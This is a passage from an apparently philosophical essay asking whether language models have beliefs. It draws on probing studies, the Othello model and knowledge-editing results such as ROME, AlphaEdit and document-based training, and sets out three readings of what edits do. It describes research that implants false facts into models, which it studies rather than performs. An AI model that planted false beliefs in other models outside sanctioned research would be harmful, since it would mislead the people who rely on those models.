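Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth revealed differences between editing methods that direct questions would have missed. But behavioural tests aren't enough on their own. Models edited to change an athlete's sport gave the new sport when asked, but probes gave the clearest evidence that some of these edits had left the old one in place.

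In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. Part of their evidence comes from a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and when researchers altered that representation of the board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. But beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for these is inconclusive. Models that write software over many steps look as if they have beliefs and plans, but users set their goals, and each session usually starts without any memory of the last.

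They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because a slight change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the underlying beliefs are stable but the model doesn't always express them. On the first view, an edit to the weights changes what every later agent starts with, while a fact in the prompt affects only one agent.

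Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a belief must be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it stores in them can't change in this way, but its activations can respond to evidence it reads during a conversation. On this view, a model might have temporary beliefs in its activations but no lasting ones in its weights. Most editing methods change the weights, so they would be changing something that helps determine what the model believes in a given conversation, rather than the beliefs themselves.

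### Three readings of the editing results

On one reading, edited models don't believe the new fact. The DiCaprio edits are the best evidence for this, because a model that believed he was Syrian should be less likely to deny it. If this reading is right, the new fact can't show that beliefs are separable. The old fact still might, because the model could have lost a belief about Rome without gaining another. That would count as separability if the old belief were gone and related beliefs remained, but there is evidence that many edits cover up old facts without removing them. This reading is much less convincing for facts taught through varied documents, because models use those facts in code, estimates and debate.

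A second reading is that edited models have the new belief but integrate it poorly. People's beliefs can have serious gaps of this kind, as Johnson and Seifert's readers and Lewis show. Models also draw some of the missing consequences when the new fact is in the prompt, so they can make these inferences. On this reading, each edit changes a single belief, and failed propagation is no more an objection to separability than it was in the case of Henry and his keys. It is hard to say, though, how poor the integration can be before the state stops being a belief. Some edited facts have hardly any connections, which is a much larger gap than the one missing connection in Lewis's beliefs.

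The third reading avoids this difficulty by treating belief as a matter of degree. It fits the results best, because propagation varies so much with the type of consequence, the fact's position in a chain and how the fact was taught. It also fits the philosophers' own standards. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria all come in degrees, and Evans allowed that people meet the generality constraint only approximately. Stich thinks that many different states can represent the same fact, each resembling the belief in it more or less closely, and that no minimum resemblance is required. He also describes a borderline case from an experiment by the psychologist E. H. Hess, in which men found a woman more attractive in a photograph where her pupils were enlarged but couldn't say why. Stich thinks the state that registered her pupils wasn't a belief, but admits that this is less clear than with rules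 of grammar, since some of the men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them.

If belief comes in degrees, a successful edit does not settle whether one belief can change alone. We also have to ask how much like a belief the changed state is, and there is no agreed scale for that. Existing methods suggest there may be a trade-off. ROME and AlphaEdit can insert a single fact, but the result has few of the connections a belief has. Training on varied documents produces something much more like a belief, but also teaches a whole group of supporting claims.
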